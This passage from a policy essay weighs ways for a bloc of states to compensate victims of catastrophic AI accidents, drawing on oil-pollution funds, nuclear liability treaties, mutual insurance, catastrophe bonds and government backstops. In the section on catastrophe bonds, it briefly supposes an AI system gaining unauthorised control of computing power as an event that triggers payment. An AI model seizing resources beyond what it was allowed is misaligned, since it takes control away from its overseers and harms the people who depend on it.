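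Whether victims can claim depends on where the damage occurs, not on the ship's flag. The Fund convention, as reproduced by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, applies "exclusively" to pollution damage in a member state's territory or exclusive economic zone. The Fund can therefore pay when a tanker registered in a non-member state pollutes a member's beach, but it cannot pay for damage to a non-member's beach, even if the tanker is registered in a member state.

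Foreign shipowners still have to take part. The liability convention requires each party to ensure that any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo is insured when it enters or leaves that party's ports, wherever the ship is registered. Because insurance is a condition of market access, most victims don't have to pursue an owner abroad.

Charging the companies that receive the oil reflects common origin, because their trade brings the tankers. Limiting the cover to members' coasts reflects common uncertainty, since any coastal member might suffer the next spill. But the limit leaves fishermen in a non-member state with no claim on the Fund, even if the oil was on its way to a member's refinery.

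### Why AI has no ready-made scheme

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares nuclear liability with vaccine compensation, lending in financial crises and environmental agreements. The most encouraging case for outsiders is the vaccine programmes that international bodies set up during the COVID-19 pandemic. These programmes paid people for injuries without requiring proof that a manufacturer was at fault, including in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Manufacturers could deliver vaccines without first working out their liability in every country.

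Tran sorts risks by complexity and by how quickly governments have to respond, and finds that AI does not fit into one category. A chatbot that gives a patient false medical advice harms an identifiable person, while an AI attack on a power grid might require several governments to act within hours. Tran suggests that a workable system would probably combine strict liability, compensation funds, international risk-sharing and a way to direct claims to one responsible party.

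Tran chose not to design an institution because the political and economic barriers to a global agreement are high. China and the United States have reasons to avoid liability that might slow them down. Governments have not agreed what counts as an AI incident, and high compulsory insurance requirements could exclude countries with little capital. It is also unclear who in the supply chain should be liable, and the company running a model may be a small firm that could not pay.

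These are good reasons to doubt that a universal treaty is close, but less convincing reasons for a bloc to wait, because a small group can agree on definitions for its own pool and revise them later.

Drafters should also check Tran's account of the nuclear treaties against the texts. Tran wrongly attributes the Brussels layers of €500 million and €300 million to the Paris Convention. Article 9 of the Paris Convention exempts operators from liability for accidents directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, but Tran reports that the convention has no exemption for armed conflict. A similar clause for AI could leave victims of a state-backed cyberattack without compensation if a court classed the attack as hostilities.

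*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure it. They alone would be liable, so a victim could not sue the hospital or bank that was using the model.

Trout draws on the American nuclear industry, whose operators American courts can hold liable. Exclusive liability is dangerous when the developer is abroad, because if the bloc cannot collect from the developer, victims have lost the right to sue the only company they could have collected from. A bloc should therefore make liability exclusive only for developers that have already deposited enough money or insurance.

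### Developers that pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The proposal is modeled on the American funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer would have a reason to push the others to be careful, because it might have to pay for their mistakes.

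Suppose one of five equally risky developers causes a $10 billion loss and can pay only $4 billion. The other four would each pay $1.5 billion to cover the remaining $6 billion. If two of them were outside the bloc and refused, the other two would have to pay $3 billion each, or the victims would not be fully compensated.

Friedman's scheme relies on American institutions and would need several changes to work across borders. A Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to open its safety records to an American rival, and secrecy rules might forbid it. Developers in the bloc could therefore end up guaranteeing companies they cannot monitor. The bloc could avoid this by covering only accidents that contributors cause and by making contribution a condition of selling in its market. Every member state would also have to change its competition law to let rivals agree on safety practices. Friedman acknowledges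 that the scheme needs effective liability law, and a bloc would need similar law in every member state.

Developers could also set up their own insurer. In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) proposes mutual pools for particular industries, modelled on the Protection and Indemnity Clubs through which shipowners have insured one another since 1855. She writes that insurers such as AIG and W. R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI liabilities from ordinary business policies, so companies may have few alternatives.

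Shipowners' clubs already have members from many countries, and the largest clubs share their biggest claims with one another. Ports require insurance, which gives owners a strong reason to join. AI pools would need a similar requirement, or the riskiest developers could stay out. A pool of frontier developers would also have very few members, so a single disaster could exhaust it. Pools of businesses that use AI, such as hospitals or banks, could spread ordinary losses much better.

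A mutual insurer can sometimes discipline its members. Trout describes an American nuclear mutual whose members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. The institute once forced out a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the regulator. Trout thinks the threat of government action helped make the institute effective. An international AI pool would have no single regulator behind it, so the bloc would have to agree which authority receives such warnings.

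### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond passes the financial risk of a disaster to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how one could work for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them interest every year. After a disaster of a defined kind, the entity would use some or all of the money for compensation, and the investors would lose that amount. Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay less interest.

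The amounts would be small at first. AI Frontiers assumes investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would ask for 10 to 14 per cent interest. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. That would cover at most 5 per cent of the losses in the example. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but investors may hesitate because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their shares in technology companies.

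The proposal does not depend on any one country's law, although all five developers it names belong to American companies. It appeals to a bloc mainly because the money is available before an accident, so nobody has to collect it from a foreign developer afterwards. The bloc could require the entity to hold its assets in a member state and to pay victims in non-member states too.

The drafter would also have to choose what triggers payment. A court judgment is accurate but slow, and the bond would have to specify which country's courts count. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of more than a set amount of computing power, would release the money sooner but might not match the harm. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two, so that the event sets the money aside and a court later confirms who is liable. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the whole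 industry exceed a set total. That avoids disputes over which developer was responsible, but careless developers would bear less of the cost of their own failures.

### Governments as the last insurer

Private insurers and investors will cover losses only up to a limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a government backstop based on the US Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Under the Act, insurers provide about the first $500 million after an accident, and the nuclear industry jointly provides about $13 billion. The government covers the excess, though for large commercial reactors the Act sets no amount and instead commits Congress to review the accident and decide what is needed. A government that made such a promise to AI developers could demand security measures, openness and regular premiums in return.

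*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge a compulsory fee for every training run above a computing threshold. Officials would set the fees using a survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that were more common than respondents had predicted. Trout expects this to reveal what developers know about the risks without exposing their technical secrets.

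Both plans assume a single government, and the agencies they mention are American. In a bloc, a developer might move its training to whichever member charged the lowest fee, so members would need a common fee scale. They would also have to decide whose taxpayers would compensate foreign victims.

One option is to use the Brussels layers. In the example, the developer's insurance might pay the first $4 billion, its home state the next $3 billion and all the members together the last $3 billion. If the home state had not joined, members would have to cover its $3 billion themselves or pay victims 70 per cent of the $10 billion.

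### Public money for private risk

Tran's main objection to a public scheme is that taxpayers would bear the losses while companies kept the profits. Vaccines protect the whole population, but it is less clear that commercial AI does. Governments might also regulate less strictly if they could pass the cost of accidents to a common fund.

A bloc can answer much of this by using public money only as a last resort and charging for that protection. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest net revenue. But that is weak evidence that a public backstop is inexpensive, because no American reactor accident has exhausted the private layers and required the backstop to pay.

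The objection is strongest when taxpayers in the bloc compensate foreigners for a foreign company's accident. Members allow the work and tax the profits of developers based in the bloc, but do neither for developers based elsewhere. When a developer is based elsewhere, there is a good case for paying outside victims only from money that the bloc collects from the developer or its home state.

### Careless developers and careless governments

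Insurance can make the insured less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman would reduce it by making a developer spend everything it has before other developers contribute. He recognises that this could destroy a company whose safety work the industry needs, or let a foreign competitor buy its assets. He therefore also considers a lower threshold, beyond which the other developers' contributions would be a loan.

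A company without insurance may be no more careful than an insured one. A developer that can pay at most $4 billion has no more financial reason to avoid a $10 billion loss than a $4 billion one. Trout argues that compulsory insurance improves on this, because the developer has to pay premiums for losses far beyond its own means.

If a bloc paid every victim regardless of where an accident began, a developer's home state outside the bloc would have less reason to supervise its laboratories. After paying, the bloc should therefore take over the victims' claims against the developer. Under a related provision of the 1997 nuclear convention, a state may let members recover the public money they paid from an operator at fault.

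### Proving the cause

A victim may be unable to show which AI system caused the damage, let alone how. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove negligence but still has to link the harm to the developer's system. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it.

The nuclear treaties offer two useful rules. Under Article 3 of the Paris Convention, if a nuclear accident and some other event together cause damage that a court cannot reasonably separate, all of it counts as nuclear damage. An AI agreement could apply the same rule when an AI agent and a human hacker attack the same network. Article 8 normally gives victims 30 years from the accident to claim for death or injury and ten years for other damage. For AI, counting from the date the incident became public would make more sense, since an intrusion can stay hidden.

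The bloc could also require developers to keep records of what their agents do. If a developer refused to hand over the relevant records, the fund could presume that the developer's system was involved. These rules would help much less with freely downloadable models, because the developer has no records of what other people do with them.

### Collecting from a developer with nothing in the bloc

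To make sure it can collect the $2 billion levy in the example, the bloc should require a deposit, a bond or insurance before the developer enters its market, as it should for fines.

The bloc could also copy the oil fund and charge the buyers. If companies in the bloc spend $20 billion a year on AI services from outside developers, a 1 per cent charge would raise $200 million a year, or $2 billion over ten years. Every payer would be subject to a member's courts. Small customers could be exempt, as small receivers of oil are. But companies in the bloc would bear part of the cost, and customers of careful developers would help to pay for careless ones. A higher rate for developers with poor safety records would partly correct this.

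Neither method raises money from a developer that sells nothing in the bloc. Its home state would have to join the scheme, or agree separately to pay when its companies cannot. Until it does, the bloc should not count the levy as part of the fund when promising victims a rate of payment.

### Losses too large for any fund

Insurers need a limit on the most they could lose, which is one of the conditions for insurability that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts from Berliner's 1982 list. Losses from an AI accident may have no such limit, and if many members depend on the same model, they will suffer losses at the same time.

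Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A pool of $6 billion would cover 4.8 per cent of the hurricane damage and about 0.04 per cent of the pandemic's cost. Trout points out that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either.

Existing funds cap what they pay for large losses. The 1992 oil fund, for example, capped compensation for a spill before November 2003 at 135 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), including what the shipowner paid. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, claims exceeded the cap by so much that the fund at first paid only 15 per cent of each one.

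A bloc should decide beforehand which victims to pay first if the pool runs short. If $3 billion of the losses in the example were for deaths and injuries, the pool could pay those in full and use its other $3 billion to cover 43 per cent of the remaining $7 billion. Applying that order to victims in every eligible state would protect the worst-hit people outside the bloc but leave less money for property owners inside it.
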